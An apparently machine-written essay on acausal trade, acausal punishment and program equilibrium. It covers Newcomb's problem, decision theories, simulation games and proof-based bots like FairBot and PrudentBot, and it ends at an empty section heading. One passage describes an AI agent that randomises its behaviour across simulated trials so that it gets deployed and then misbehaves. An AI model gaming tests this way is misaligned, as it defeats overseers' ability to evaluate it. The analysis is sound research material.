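# Acausal Punishment and Exclusion from Trade: Can Agents Enforce Cooperation Without Causal Contact?

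## Cooperation without contact, and what enforcement needs

Acausal punishment and exclusion from trade are two ways an agent might enforce cooperation from another agent when neither can causally affect the other. Some decision theorists hold that two such agents can still cooperate, because each can predict the other or because both reason alike, so each one's choice carries information about the other's. Ordinary cooperation usually also relies on penalties. A trader who cheats may lose customers, be taken to court or receive a short delivery in return. Whether similar penalties could enforce cooperation between agents without causal contact is a separate question from whether those agents could cooperate at all.

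### The prisoner's dilemma, once and repeated

The standard model is the prisoner's dilemma. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter (1983), in *The Prisoner’s Dilemma, Computer Tournaments and the Evolution of Cooperation*, tells it as a secret trade. A buyer and a dealer agree that each will leave a bag at an appointed place in a forest and collect the other's bag, and both know that they will never deal with each other again. To leave a full bag is to cooperate, and to leave an empty one is to defect. Hofstadter's standard payoffs, which he took from the political scientist Robert Axelrod, give each player the following:

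| One's own move | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

If the dealer's bag is full, the buyer gets 5 by leaving an empty bag and 3 by leaving a full one. If the dealer's bag is empty, the buyer gets 1 by leaving an empty bag and 0 by leaving a full one. The buyer does better by defecting in either case, so game theorists say that defection dominates. The dealer can reason the same way, so both get 1 when they could each have had 3.

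Matters change if the two agree to trade every month. Suppose each follows a policy of permanent retaliation: leave a full bag until the other leaves an empty one, and leave empty bags ever after. Let *w* be the weight that a player puts on the next round relative to the present one, whether because later gains matter less to it or because the trade may come to an end. Steady cooperation is worth 3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² + …, which sums to 3/(1 − *w*). A player who defects now gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Cooperation is at least as good when

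*w* ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

At a weight of 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 and cheating 14. At 0.2, cooperating is worth 3.75 and cheating 5.25, so the threat no longer deters. Lighter retaliation deters only more patient players. Under tit for tat, which copies the other player's last move, a player who defects once and then returns to cooperating gains 2 immediately and loses 3 in the next round, so the weight must be at least two thirds to deter this.

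Permanent retaliation is also a threat that the injured party would want to carry out. Once both players are defecting, giving a full bag earns 0 and giving an empty one earns 1, so neither has a reason to return to cooperation alone. The policy also requires little reasoning from the players. Axelrod and Hamilton's *The evolution of cooperation* (1981) presents a model in which reciprocity can become established among organisms, from bacteria to primates, as long as the same pair may meet again.

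Enforcement through repeated trade depends on future rounds. Hofstadter imagines a buyer who secretly learns that the dealer will be dead within a month or two. After years of honest trade, the buyer is now strongly tempted to leave an empty bag, because the dealer will have few chances to retaliate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) sets out an argument that a last round known to both players in advance does even more damage. No punishment can follow a defection in the last round, so both defect there. The round before it then has no later cooperation to protect, so both defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round, back to the first.

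Enforcement in the monthly trade therefore depends on each player seeing what the other did and having a later move in which to respond. With neither, the players are back to a single exchange in the forest, and each can rely only on what they can work out about the other beforehand. The dealer packs her bag without seeing the buyer's, but she may know a good deal about how the buyer thinks.

### Newcomb's problem and the decision theories

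Two thought experiments show how that knowledge might matter. In the first, an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself in another room. The second is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969 and named after the physicist William Newcomb. An agent can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one holding $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and left it empty if she expected the agent to take both. David Lewis observed in 1979 that the dilemma against a copy is a Newcomb problem for each player, because each player's cooperation is evidence of the other's but doesn't cause it. Decision theorists disagree about how much such evidence should count.

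Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act with the best expected causal effects. The million is already in the box or it is not, so a causal decision theorist takes both boxes and gets $1,000 more than the opaque box alone would have given her. She also defects against a copy of herself. If *q* is her probability that the copy cooperates, cooperating is worth 3*q* and defecting is worth 1 + 4*q*, so defecting is better by 1 + *q* for any *q*. In the terms of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, cooperating with one's twin is auspicious but not efficacious. Causal decision theorists know that people who take one box end up richer, and they reply that the set-up rewards irrationality. They can also accept that a sensible person would cultivate a disposition to take one box before the predictor decides, but deny that taking one box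 is rational when the time comes to choose.

Under evidential decision theory (EDT), one should choose the act with the best expected outcome, given that one does it. With a predictor who is right 99 times in 100, taking one box goes with an expected $990,000 and taking both with an expected $11,000, so an evidential decision theorist takes one. Against an imperfect copy whose move matches one's own with probability *r*, whichever move one makes, cooperating has an expected payoff of 3*r* and defecting 5 − 4*r*. Cooperating is therefore better when *r* exceeds 5/7, or about 71 per cent.

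Functional decision theory (FDT) is the view that one should choose as if fixing the output of one's decision procedure wherever it runs and wherever someone predicts it. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) compare the agent and the predictor's model of her to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither affects the other, yet both give the same answer to the same sum. Their agent cooperates with her twin and takes one box in Newcomb's problem, as evidential decision theory (EDT) also recommends. She departs from EDT when a correlation does not come from something computing or predicting her decision. In their example, a lesion causes both a taste for smoking and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Standard EDT advises against smoking because smoking is evidence of the lesion, and so of cancer. The functional decision theorist smokes, since the lesion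 neither computes nor predicts her choice. Yudkowsky and Soares also reject the charge that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality. They answer that the predictor responds to what people will do, not to how they decide, and that anyone can get the million by predictably taking one box.

An agent with an updateless policy chooses the plan that looks best before it knows its own situation, and follows that plan even when it could later do better by deviating. In a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, the first box holds $1,000, and the predictor puts $1 million in the second only if it predicts that the person would leave the $1,000 on seeing the million. Someone who sees the million could take both boxes and be certain of getting $1,000 more. The best plan in advance is still to leave the $1,000, because people who plan to take it will rarely find the million. Evidential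 decision theorists, who take only the opaque box in the original problem, would take both boxes here, because they can already see the money and their choice gives them no further evidence about whether it is there.

### Hofstadter's letter to twenty friends

Hofstadter had his own argument for cooperating with people who think as one does, and in 1983 he tried it on twenty friends. *Metamagical Themas* (Hofstadter, 1985) reprints his column describing the experiment. He wrote to the friends and asked each to choose C or D, without consulting anyone, as their move in a prisoner's dilemma with each of the other nineteen. The payoffs were $5, $3, $1 and $0. Each person would get $57 if everyone chose C and $19 if everyone chose D. A lone defector among cooperators would get $95.

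Hofstadter expected most of them to cooperate. He argued that if reasoning can determine the right choice, everyone who reasons properly will make the same choice, just as two schoolchildren a continent apart will both find that 507 divided by 13 is 39. Such people will either all cooperate and get $57 each or all defect and get $19 each, so cooperating is better. He called a group superrational when its members are rational, count on one another to be rational, count on one another to count on it, and so on. Superrationality means cooperating because others who reason the same way will make the same choice.

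Fourteen of the twenty defected and earned $43 each, while the six who cooperated earned $15 each. Several defectors gave the causal decision theorist's reason. Sidney Nagel said that "what I do isn't going to affect what anybody else does" and that he might as well treat everything else as fixed. Axelrod, the authority on cooperation in the repeated game, saw no reason to cooperate in a single round. Scott Buresh came closest to Hofstadter's argument. He assumed that the others were deliberating as he was, noticed that he felt like cooperating about a third of the time, predicted six or seven cooperators, and defected. His prediction was accurate, but although he had used his own thinking to predict the others' choices, he didn't treat his final decision as evidence of what they would do.

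The six cooperators were little comfort to Hofstadter. One had flipped a coin. Charles Brenner cooperated because he did not want to be recorded as a defector in an international journal, so he was responding to ordinary enforcement by reputation, which the game was designed to exclude.

Hofstadter's sample was limited to twenty friends playing for small sums, and he later wished he had included a paragraph telling them all that everyone else was rational and had read the same text. Even so, the result illustrates that people can be similar without being superrational. The players were bright and knew the others were too, but most did not regard their own choice as bearing on anyone else's.

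The logician Bob Wolf, one of the friends, later devised a game that shows how little doubt it takes to undo this kind of cooperation. Each of twenty people can push a button for a sure $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but if anyone pushes, those who refrained get nothing. Refraining has the higher expected payoff only if the chance that all nineteen others refrain is above 10 per cent. If they decide independently, each must be about 89 per cent likely to refrain. A player who notices himself wavering slightly has grounds to suspect that the others are wavering too, which gives him a reason to push. Hofstadter called this reverberant doubt. A penalty for pushing would stop it, but the players cannot impose one.

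### Acausal trade

Superrational players cooperate because they are alike. Acausal trade is a bolder proposal in which two agents with no contact each do what the other wants because they predict that the other will reciprocate. The agents need not resemble each other or want the same things. Neither needs to be certain that the other exists, as long as each can estimate the probability that such a partner exists and adjust its efforts accordingly. They may be too far apart for any signal to pass between them, or one may live in the other's future.

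The entry on the idea at LessWrong, an online forum, gives the example of one agent that values time above all and another that values space. Either may find itself in surroundings rich in one resource and poor in the other. The time-valuing agent can do little for its own goal with abundant space, but the space-valuing agent could do a great deal with it, and the reverse is true of abundant time. Across all the surroundings in which the agents might run, both goals fare better if each agent works for the other's goal whenever it finds itself among the other's preferred resource than if each works only for its own. Each will do this if it concludes that the other does the same, even though neither receives a message, a payment or proof of delivery.

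Without proof of delivery, cheating looks easy, and the LessWrong entry seems to both support and counter this impression. It states that agents in a true acausal trade "cannot count on reputation, retaliation, or outside enforcement", but also that each agent knows that if it defects, the other will probably know this and defect too. According to the entry, a sufficiently intelligent partner would also have predicted an agent's plan to back out at the last moment, after the partner had committed itself.

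In the forest trade, an agent whose partner foresees its defection gets 1 instead of the 3 it could have had. A dealer in the monthly game who lost 2 for the same reason would call it retaliation. Agents without causal contact cannot retaliate, however, if retaliation means a response that comes after the offence and reaches the offender because of it. A partner can still refuse to cooperate with an agent it predicts will defect, since this requires no contact. The refusal could have the same effect on incentives as retaliation, but only if many other conditions hold. The LessWrong entry assumes most of them, including that each agent can "somehow" predict the other very well.

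### The four requirements

All enforcement, near or far, requires detection, a conditional response, execution and a responsive target. The monthly trade meets these four requirements so easily that they hardly seem separate.

Detection means finding out who cooperates. The dealer can open the bag and look, but an agent without contact has to infer what another agent does from what it knows about that agent's reasoning or circumstances. The clearest case, though an artificial one, is computer programs that can read each other's code before they move.

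The enforcer's conduct must then depend on what it finds, because an agent that helps everybody or nobody gives others no reason to cooperate. This conditional response is hard to define when both sides attempt it at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two players who can see each other's intentions, one resolved to do whatever the other does and the other resolved to do the opposite. No pair of moves satisfies both resolutions. If both players resolve to imitate, mutual cooperation and mutual defection each satisfy both resolutions, so the resolutions alone don't determine which outcome occurs.

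Execution means that the enforcer actually does what its policy prescribes. In the monthly trade this is easy, because leaving an empty bag is the best response to an empty bag. In other cases it can be hard, as another of Hofstadter's puzzles shows. Twenty people who cannot communicate may each send in their name for a billion-dollar prize, which the sender wins only if exactly one name arrives. If they all reason alike, the best plan is for each to roll a twenty-sided die and send their name only on one particular number, which gives the group about a 38 per cent chance that someone wins. But if the others keep to the plan, a player who has rolled a losing number would have a 38 per cent chance at the billion by breaking it and no chance by keeping it. If all twenty reason this way, they all send their names and nobody wins. Hofstadter's answer was that someone who would ignore the die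 had never decided to abide by it. That may be right about what "decide" means, but it does not explain how an agent becomes one that abides by its plan.

Finally, the target's choice has to depend on the response. In repeated play, this requires the target to put a weight of at least 0.5 on the next round. For a target out of reach, it depends on how the target reasons. A causal decision theorist who learns that a distant agent has already predicted her choice and acted on the prediction will treat that agent's conduct as settled, and defect. She might have cared about the response earlier if she could have influenced the prediction by shaping her own disposition, but she can't do this if no causal path runs from her to the predictor at any time. An evidential or functional decision theorist may well take the response into account if her choice and the prediction are closely enough connected.

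Exclusion withholds from an agent the help that cooperators receive. This leaves the agent at its baseline, the position it would have been in had nobody demanded anything of it. Exclusion is the only sanction that fits naturally with evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), the proposal to benefit distant agents' values because doing so is evidence that similar reasoners benefit one's own. Acausal punishment pushes an agent below its baseline. The punisher harms the agent, its copies or what it values because the punisher predicted that the agent would not cooperate, and the two cannot interact when the agent decides whether to cooperate. An example is Roko's basilisk, the story of a future AI that torments people who foresaw it and did not help to create it.

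## How a distant agent could know who cooperates

To use exclusion or acausal punishment, an agent has to tell cooperators from everyone else without observing them. It could simulate another agent, reason about that agent from a description, or take its own choice as evidence of what a similar agent will choose. All three methods can give wrong answers, and how much those errors matter depends on how accurate the method has to be before the other agent has any reason to cooperate.

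### The accuracy threshold

Suppose that cooperating costs the target *c* and that inclusion among those who receive help is worth *B* to it. If it cooperates, it receives help with probability *p*₁ and expects *p*₁*B* − *c*. If it refuses, it receives help with probability *p*₀ and expects *p*₀*B*. Let *D* be the difference *p*₁ − *p*₀. Cooperating is then better when

*D* × *B* > *c*.

With *c* = 2 and *B* = 5, *D* must exceed 0.4. If a detector recognises cooperators and non-cooperators equally well and is right with probability *a*, a cooperator receives help with probability *a* and a non-cooperator with probability 1 − *a*. *D* is then 2*a* − 1, which exceeds 0.4 only if the detector is right more than 70 per cent of the time. A less accurate detector is enough when inclusion is worth more. If *B* were 20, the detector would only need to be right more than 55 per cent of the time. If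 inclusion is worth less than what the target gives up by cooperating, even a perfect detector gives the target no reason to cooperate.

A detector can classify most agents correctly and still have a low *D*. If nine agents in ten cooperate, a detector that labels everybody a cooperator is right about 90 per cent of them, but its *D* is zero. Wrongly excluding cooperators and wrongly helping others both reduce *D*. In the example, a cautious detector that labels 45 per cent of cooperators and nobody else as cooperators has a high enough *D*, at 0.45, while a generous one that labels 95 per cent of cooperators and 60 per cent of the rest as cooperators has a *D* of 0.35, which is too low.

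Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017) derives an equivalent formula for two similar agents who each choose between giving the other a reward and keeping a smaller one. If each has an 80 per cent chance of cooperating when the other does and a 20 per cent chance when the other doesn't, the difference *D* is 0.6, and the reward must be worth at least 5/3 of what the giver forgoes. This difference comes entirely from the agents' similarity, since neither is a predictor, but the threshold would be the same if it had another source.

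However, it applies only to agents that count non-causal dependence. A causal decision theorist treats the response as settled, so she assigns the same probability *p* to receiving help whatever she does. She expects *pB* − *c* from cooperating and *pB* from refusing, so refusing is better by *c*. That difference doesn't depend on the detector's accuracy, so even a perfect detector gives her no incentive to cooperate.

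She would still train herself to cooperate if, as in one of Oesterheld's examples, a perfect predictor were going to copy her tonight for a game among the copies tomorrow. A distant detector that models her from general facts about minds, or from her past, gives her no such opening. (She would also have a causal reason to cooperate if she thought she might be the simulation herself, an idea that matters more for threats.)

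### Simulating the target

To simulate a target, a detector needs a description of how the target decides, a model of the situation as the target sees it, and enough computing power to run both. AI agents can ordinarily share their source code, but this requires causal contact. A distant detector would instead have to reconstruct the target, perhaps by considering many possible minds and estimating how common each one is.

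Having another agent's code would not be enough to know whether it cooperates. In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) point out that the other party might supply fake code or change it after sharing it. Simulating the agent also works only if it can't tell the simulation from reality, because an agent that can tell will cooperate only in the simulation.

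An agent that can't tell whether it is being tested may still get past the test. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) includes an example in which a tester deploys an agent only if it has behaved well in every simulated trial. The tester starts each trial with probability 4/5 and runs at most two. An agent that always misbehaves is deployed only when there is no trial, which happens 20 per cent of the time. An agent that tosses a coin on each occasion is deployed 44 per cent of the time and misbehaves in half of those cases, so it misbehaves after deployment slightly more often, 22 per cent of the time. Testing in several scenarios has a related weakness, since an agent may behave well in one scenario in the hope of misbehaving in another.

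Two agents could also try to establish trust by jointly watching a simulation of themselves. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) considers two AI agents that see a simulation of their prisoner's dilemma before playing it. If the simulated agents have no simulation to watch, the real agents know they are real. Neither can influence the other any longer, so both defect, whatever they saw.

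If the simulated agents also watch simulations, with a small chance at each level that the device stops there, no agent can be sure that it is real, and the game becomes equivalent to a repeated one. The chance of another simulation acts as the weight on the next round, so a 1 per cent chance of stopping gives a weight of 0.99, which is ample for permanent retaliation to deter defection. But this setup requires both agents to watch the same device, and distant agents have no such device. They would have to simulate each other separately, which raises the problem of endlessly nested simulations. Some programs avoid this problem, but *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) proves that, without a shared source of randomness, even these cannot achieve every outcome available to programs that can read each other's code if they rely on simulation alone.

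### When simulation has a price

A detector that has to pay for simulation may prefer to guess. Kovařík and colleagues analyse this choice with a game in which Alice considers letting a company called Bobble manage her savings of $100,000 with an AI assistant. If Bobble cooperates, they split a profit of $50,000. If it defects, it takes everything. For $7,000, Alice can have a programmer simulate the AI and find out what it will do, after which she trusts Bobble only if the AI is going to cooperate. The payoffs, in thousands of dollars with Alice's first, are:

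| Alice's choice | Bobble cooperates | Bobble defects |
|---|---|---|
| Trust blindly | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Simulate first | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |
| Walk out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If Alice can't simulate Bobble, she walks out. If she can, Bobble still won't always cooperate, because Alice would then save the $7,000 and trust it blindly, and Bobble would do better by defecting. In one equilibrium, Alice simulates 5/6 of the time and trusts blindly otherwise, while Bobble defects 7 per cent of the time. Bobble then earns $25,000 on average whether it cooperates or defects. Alice does equally well by simulating or trusting blindly, because the $7,000 simulation saves her from a $100,000 loss 7 per cent of the time, which is worth $7,000 on average. She gains $16,250 on average compared with walking out.

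Alice simulates Bobble just often enough to meet the accuracy threshold. Her trust is worth 150 to Bobble if it defects, and cooperating means giving up 125 of that, so *D* must be at least 125/150, or 5/6. Bobble is certain of her trust if it cooperates and has a 1/6 chance of it if it defects, which makes *D* exactly 5/6. Lowering the price of simulation makes Bobble defect less often, 1 per cent of the time at $1,000, but doesn't make Alice simulate more often. Above $20,000, simulation costs more than it can earn her, and the arrangement collapses. At any positive price there is also an equilibrium in which Bobble usually defects and Alice walks out without simulating it.

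Kovařík and colleagues prove that, in a broad class of games, easy enough simulation makes possible an equilibrium that is better for both players. These are roughly the games in which the only obstacle to cooperation is a lack of trust in the player who can be simulated. In other games, simulation can hurt both players. In one of their examples, two people can found a profitable company together, and one of them would then protect her share with a four-letter password. Her partner won't risk jail to guess among 456,976 possibilities, but if he can easily simulate her choice of password, he will steal the money. She can foresee this, so she never joins him. A detector that can predict whether its target cooperates may also be able to predict much else that the target would rather keep private.

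In their main model, simulation reveals exactly what the target will do, even if the target randomises. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption, so Alice learns only the probability of each action. In this version, she gains 20 if her partner Bob's robot cooperates and loses 100 if it defects, and simulating the robot lowers her payoff by 2. Alice would trust a robot that always cooperates, but she would also trust one that cooperates 99 per cent of the time, and Bob earns more with the second. He can keep lowering the rate until it reaches 5/6, where Alice's expected gain from trusting him is zero. Simulating can then no longer make up for the payoff she loses by doing it, so she walks out without simulating.

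Alice does better if she can also trust Bob a little, with 10 to gain and 25 to lose. Bob must now have the robot cooperate about 88 per cent of the time, or she will switch to this safer option. At that rate, full trust earns her nearly 6, enough to make the simulation worthwhile. So a detector that can vary how much it helps may gain more from simulation than one that must either help fully or exclude. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues prove that deciding whether simulation helps in an arbitrary game is NP-hard, which means that no known method does it efficiently in every case.

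All these games include a causal link between the players. Bobble and Bob choose their programs before Alice decides whether to look, and their choices causally affect what she finds. So even a causal decision theorist in Bobble's position has a reason to cooperate. Distant agents would have to spend resources on simulation without this advantage.

### Reasoning from a description

A detector that has the target's code can check it without running it. The crudest way is to compare texts and cooperate only with an agent whose program is identical to one's own. This takes little computation and is hard to fool, but Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer observe that it requires the full source code and exceptionally careful coordination on which program to use. Two agents whose programs differed only in the name of a variable would exclude each other, and agents who have never exchanged a message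 have no obvious way to settle on the same text.

A proof that the target will cooperate is less fragile, because it depends on what the program does and can cover situations that no trial run included. Searching for a proof takes time and can fail, since no general procedure can work out what every possible program will do. A detector that helps only when it has a proof will exclude some cooperators but won't help any defectors. In the example with *c* = 2 and *B* = 5, such a detector is good enough if it can find proofs for more than 40 per cent of cooperators. All of this assumes that the description is correct, because a proof about a program applies to a distant agent only if that agent actually runs the program.

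Without access to an agent's code, a detector can still reason about kinds of agent, for instance about how evolution shapes the values of intelligent species. Oesterheld expects such research to yield educated guesses about distant civilisations, but these guesses are about whole populations. A detector that believes most members of a species cooperate will treat them all alike, so one member's choice makes little difference to how that member is treated unless the choice is good evidence of what the others do.

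### Inference from one's own choice

An agent can use its own choice as evidence of what another agent chooses. This takes almost no computation and doesn't require the other agent's code, but the agent must know how similar the two of them are. In thought experiments the agents are often copies, but Oesterheld himself doubts that real agents will often be that similar.

An agent's own choice also stops being good evidence about other agents' choices once she has better evidence. Oesterheld imagines twenty similar people playing a game by post. Each can cooperate (C), which adds $2 to every other player's payoff, or defect (D), which adds $5 to their own. One player is about to send a card marked C when a postal worker tells her that 18of the other 19 will defect. His predictions are almost flawless, so her own choice is no longer much evidence about theirs, and she changes her card to D.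 The others have heard similar predictions and done the same. They would also have defected if they had heard that everyone else was going to cooperate. Oesterheld concludes that "lack of knowledge is evidential power". The players could have protected themselves with an updateless policy of cooperating whatever the postal worker said, and he would then have predicted more cooperation.

The story suggests that a detector can't simply combine its methods. Once it has simulated the target accurately, it knows what the target will do, so its own choice no longer provides evidence about that. If this evidence was its reason for helping, it will now help only if it has another motive or had already adopted a policy of helping.

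### What the target has to know

The threshold depends on the target's own estimate of *D*. Even an extremely accurate detector has no influence unless the target knows, or at least guesses, that it exists, what it wants and how it responds.

Oesterheld thinks that agents can serve distant values without knowing them precisely. If the values of evolved beings lie close together, an agent whose estimate of them is roughly right will benefit somebody, even if not the beings it had in mind. If the values form small, isolated clusters, a slightly wrong estimate may benefit nobody. Enforcement requires more precision in either case, because a detector that rewards agents for serving its own goals has no reason to reward a target that has mistakenly served someone else's.

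The target may also imagine detectors with opposite demands. *Who's afraid of acausal trades*, a post on LessWrong, argues that for any trading partner one might describe, there are arbitrarily many rivals who want something different. Suppose the target is sure that some perfect detector exists, and thinks it 60 per cent likely that this detector rewards a certain act and 40 per cent likely that it rewards refraining. Performing the act then raises the chance of help by only 0.2, half of what the example requires. If the two demands are equally likely, *D* is zero. The target could try to work out which is more probable, but according to the post, any one partner is so improbable that the effort would be wasted.

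Differences in ability create another problem. A superintelligence might be able to simulate a human being in detail, but a human being can't simulate a superintelligence. The weaker agent therefore can't check whether the stronger one's help depends on the weaker one's choice, so the stronger one could withhold its help without the weaker one knowing. Prediction sometimes doesn't require a detailed simulation. A novice can know that a chess program will beat her, for example, even though she can't predict any of its moves. It is less clear that this kind of reasoning can show that a powerful agent would help in return for cooperation it could get without helping.

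### Partners who may not exist

Neither agent can observe that the other exists. The LessWrong entry on acausal trade suggests that a superintelligence might infer that there are others, since agents with almost any goal would tend to become more intelligent in order to achieve it. But an agent's evidence may depend on where it lives. Oesterheld describes a universe with laws so simple that its inhabitants find it simpler to believe that no other exists. They might cooperate with one another and never consider anyone outside. Oesterheld argues that others should help them anyway, but excluding them would not change their behaviour.

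Doubt about whether the detector exists makes the threshold harder to meet. If the detector exists with probability *q* and is right with probability *a*, *D* falls to *q*(2*a* − 1). With a detector that is right 90 per cent of the time, the target in the example must be more than 50 per cent confident that the detector exists for *D* to exceed the threshold.

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong argued in 2017 that such doubts also reduce how much each side offers. In his series of posts *Acausal trade*, agents in separate rooms will never meet and can't be sure the others exist, but each can sacrifice some of its own utility to raise another's. In the two-agent case, an agent gives up *x*²/2 of its own utility to raise the other's by *x*, so each further benefit takes a larger sacrifice. If both are certain to exist, each raises the other's utility by 1, gives up 1/2 of its own, and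 comes out 1/2 ahead.

Now let each believe that the other exists with probability *q*. It is worth giving only up to the point where the marginal cost reaches *q*, so each gives *q* at a cost of *q*²/2. Each receives *q* from the other with probability *q*, so its expected net gain is

*q* × *q* − *q*²/2 = *q*²/2.

Halving *q* from 1 to 0.5 cuts the gain to a quarter, from 0.5 to 0.125. At *q* = 0.1 the gain is 0.005, a hundredth of its value at *q* = 1. Armstrong calls this a double decrease, because the partner is less likely to exist and also gives less if it does. Doubts about the partner's values or honesty have a similar effect. These doubts also weaken exclusion as a punishment, since an excluded agent loses only the gains from trade.

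How steeply the gains from trade fall depends on how quickly returns diminish. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) studies two types of agent that can each devote resources to their own goals or the other's. When the value of resources grows with their square root, the gains fall roughly with the square of each type's belief in the other, as in Armstrong's model. When value grows logarithmically, the gains fall more slowly, because the first resources devoted to a neglected goal are worth so much that it makes sense to give some even to an unlikely partner. The paper also shows that the same beliefs can account for doubts about whether other agents reason similarly enough to cooperate at all.

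Having many possible partners could make up for the loss. In Armstrong's model, a hundred partners who each exist with probability 0.1 together offer as much as one who certainly exists, if an agent can help each of them separately on the same terms. The agent would then lose little if any one of them excluded it, since each accounts for only a hundredth of its gains.

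## Programs that cooperate only with cooperators

Many of these doubts disappear in a program game, where each player submits a program to choose its move, and each program receives the other's source code before choosing. A player in a prisoner's dilemma can therefore submit a program that won't cooperate with defectors, even in a single round with simultaneous moves.

### Program equilibrium

The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced program equilibrium in 2004. It is a pair of programs such that neither player could do better by changing only their own program. His example for the prisoner's dilemma is a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) notes that the same program had already appeared in papers from 1984 and 1988. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues call it CliqueBot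 in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). The program needs its own text to make the comparison, and *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) mentions the standard solution, which is to write a program that can reproduce its own source code.

With Axelrod's payoffs, two players who both submit CliqueBot get 3 each. A player who submits anything else against CliqueBot, even a program that always cooperates, faces defection and gets at most 1. In the monthly trade, an empty bag one month led to an empty bag the next. CliqueBot responds in the same round because it can read the other program's text before either program moves. The program also runs as written, so nobody has to decide whether to carry out the sanction.

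Tennenholtz proved that such threats can sustain a wide range of outcomes. His result is a folk theorem, similar to the one for repeated games. If the players could produce a set of payoffs by choosing their strategies independently, and each player gets at least her guaranteed minimum, then some program equilibrium gives those payoffs. A player's guaranteed minimum is the lowest payoff the others can hold her to if she knows their strategies and responds as well as she can. In the prisoner's dilemma it is 1, because a player can always defect.

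In such an equilibrium, all the players submit the same program text. It specifies a strategy for each player and an instruction to hold any player whose text differs to her minimum. A player who submits a different text therefore gets no more than her minimum, so she gains nothing by it. In the prisoner's dilemma, the threatened response is only a refusal to cooperate. In games where players can damage each other, a player's minimum may be lower than what she would get if the others left her alone, so some of these equilibria depend on threats of harm.

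### Why copy-matching is fragile

CliqueBot excludes any program whose code differs even trivially from its own, so it enforces identical code and only incidentally enforces cooperation. Barasz and colleagues compare a population of these programs to a war between incompatible cliques.

One fix is to give the program a list of acceptable texts. But somebody has to work out in advance which programs belong on it, and each of those programs has to accept the program that contains the list. A newcomer whose program would cooperate with everyone still gets 0 from all of these programs. To tell cooperators from defectors, a program has to examine what another program does.

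### Cooperating on proof

Barasz and colleagues describe FairBot, a program that looks for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. If there is one, FairBot cooperates, and otherwise it defects. The proofs are in Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms about whole numbers that can also express statements about what programs do. If these axioms prove only true statements, no opponent can defect while FairBot cooperates.

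When FairBot plays against itself, both copies cooperate, as Vladimir Slepnev first showed. This is harder to see, because each copy seems to need proof that the other will cooperate before it does so itself, and one might expect both searches to fail and both programs to defect. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, reports that all of the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he had seen face this question without hints, including himself, got it wrong at first. The searches succeed because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

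By Löb's theorem, if a formal system can prove an assurance of the form "if this statement has a proof, then it is true", it can also prove the statement itself. This is surprising because the assurance sounds harmless. Critch's example is the Riemann Hypothesis, an unproved conjecture in mathematics. It is natural to say that if the conjecture has a proof, then it is true. But if Peano Arithmetic could prove that assurance, it could also prove the conjecture, even if the conjecture were false.

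The proof uses a sentence that refers to itself. Let A be the statement in question, and let L be the sentence "if L has a proof, then A is true". Suppose that L has a proof. The system can then prove that L has a proof, and by combining this with L it can prove A. So if L has a proof, A has one too, and the assurance then implies that A is true. This conditional, that A is true if L has a proof, is L itself, so the system has proved L. Since L has a proof, A follows.

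With FairBot, the assurance comes from the code. Let A be the statement that FairBot cooperates with FairBot. If A has a proof, FairBot will find it and cooperate, which makes A true. Peano Arithmetic can prove this conditional by working through the program, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove A. Both copies find the proof and cooperate. The same reasoning doesn't lead to mutual defection, because FairBot's code doesn't act on proofs of defection.

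The argument also works for two versions of FairBot in different programming languages, and even for some pairs that use different axioms. FairBot therefore excludes far fewer cooperators than CliqueBot does. However, it also cooperates with a program that cooperates unconditionally, so it gets 3 when it could have had 5 by defecting.

Barasz and colleagues consider this a fault and propose another program, PrudentBot, to correct it. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent cooperates with PrudentBot and that its opponent defects against a program that always defects. It cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and defects against unconditional cooperators. Barasz and colleagues also prove that a program that acts only on proofs about its opponent's behaviour cannot both cooperate with FairBot and defect against an unconditional cooperator unless it considers how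 its opponent acts toward some third program.

PrudentBot's second proof requires stronger axioms. To prove that FairBot defects against a constant defector, PrudentBot must show that FairBot will never find a proof that the constant defector cooperates. If Peano Arithmetic were inconsistent, it could prove anything, including that the constant defector cooperates, so the proof requires the assumption that Peano Arithmetic is consistent. Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. PrudentBot therefore runs the second search in Peano Arithmetic plus an axiom stating that Peano Arithmetic is consistent.

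Oddly, a program that always cooperates does worse against PrudentBot than one that always defects, scoring 0 rather than 1. A player facing PrudentBot does best by submitting a program that cooperates with it and refuses to cooperate with defectors, so PrudentBot rewards players who enforce cooperation. Barasz and colleagues defend exploiting unconditional cooperators with the example of a person who has a cold. The virus could mutate into something worse but almost certainly won't, so she may be in a prisoner's dilemma with an opponent that always cooperates. She has no reason to cooperate in return by infecting her friends. The example is less persuasive if the unconditional cooperator is an agent whose interests matter.

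### Limited searches and the benefit of the doubt

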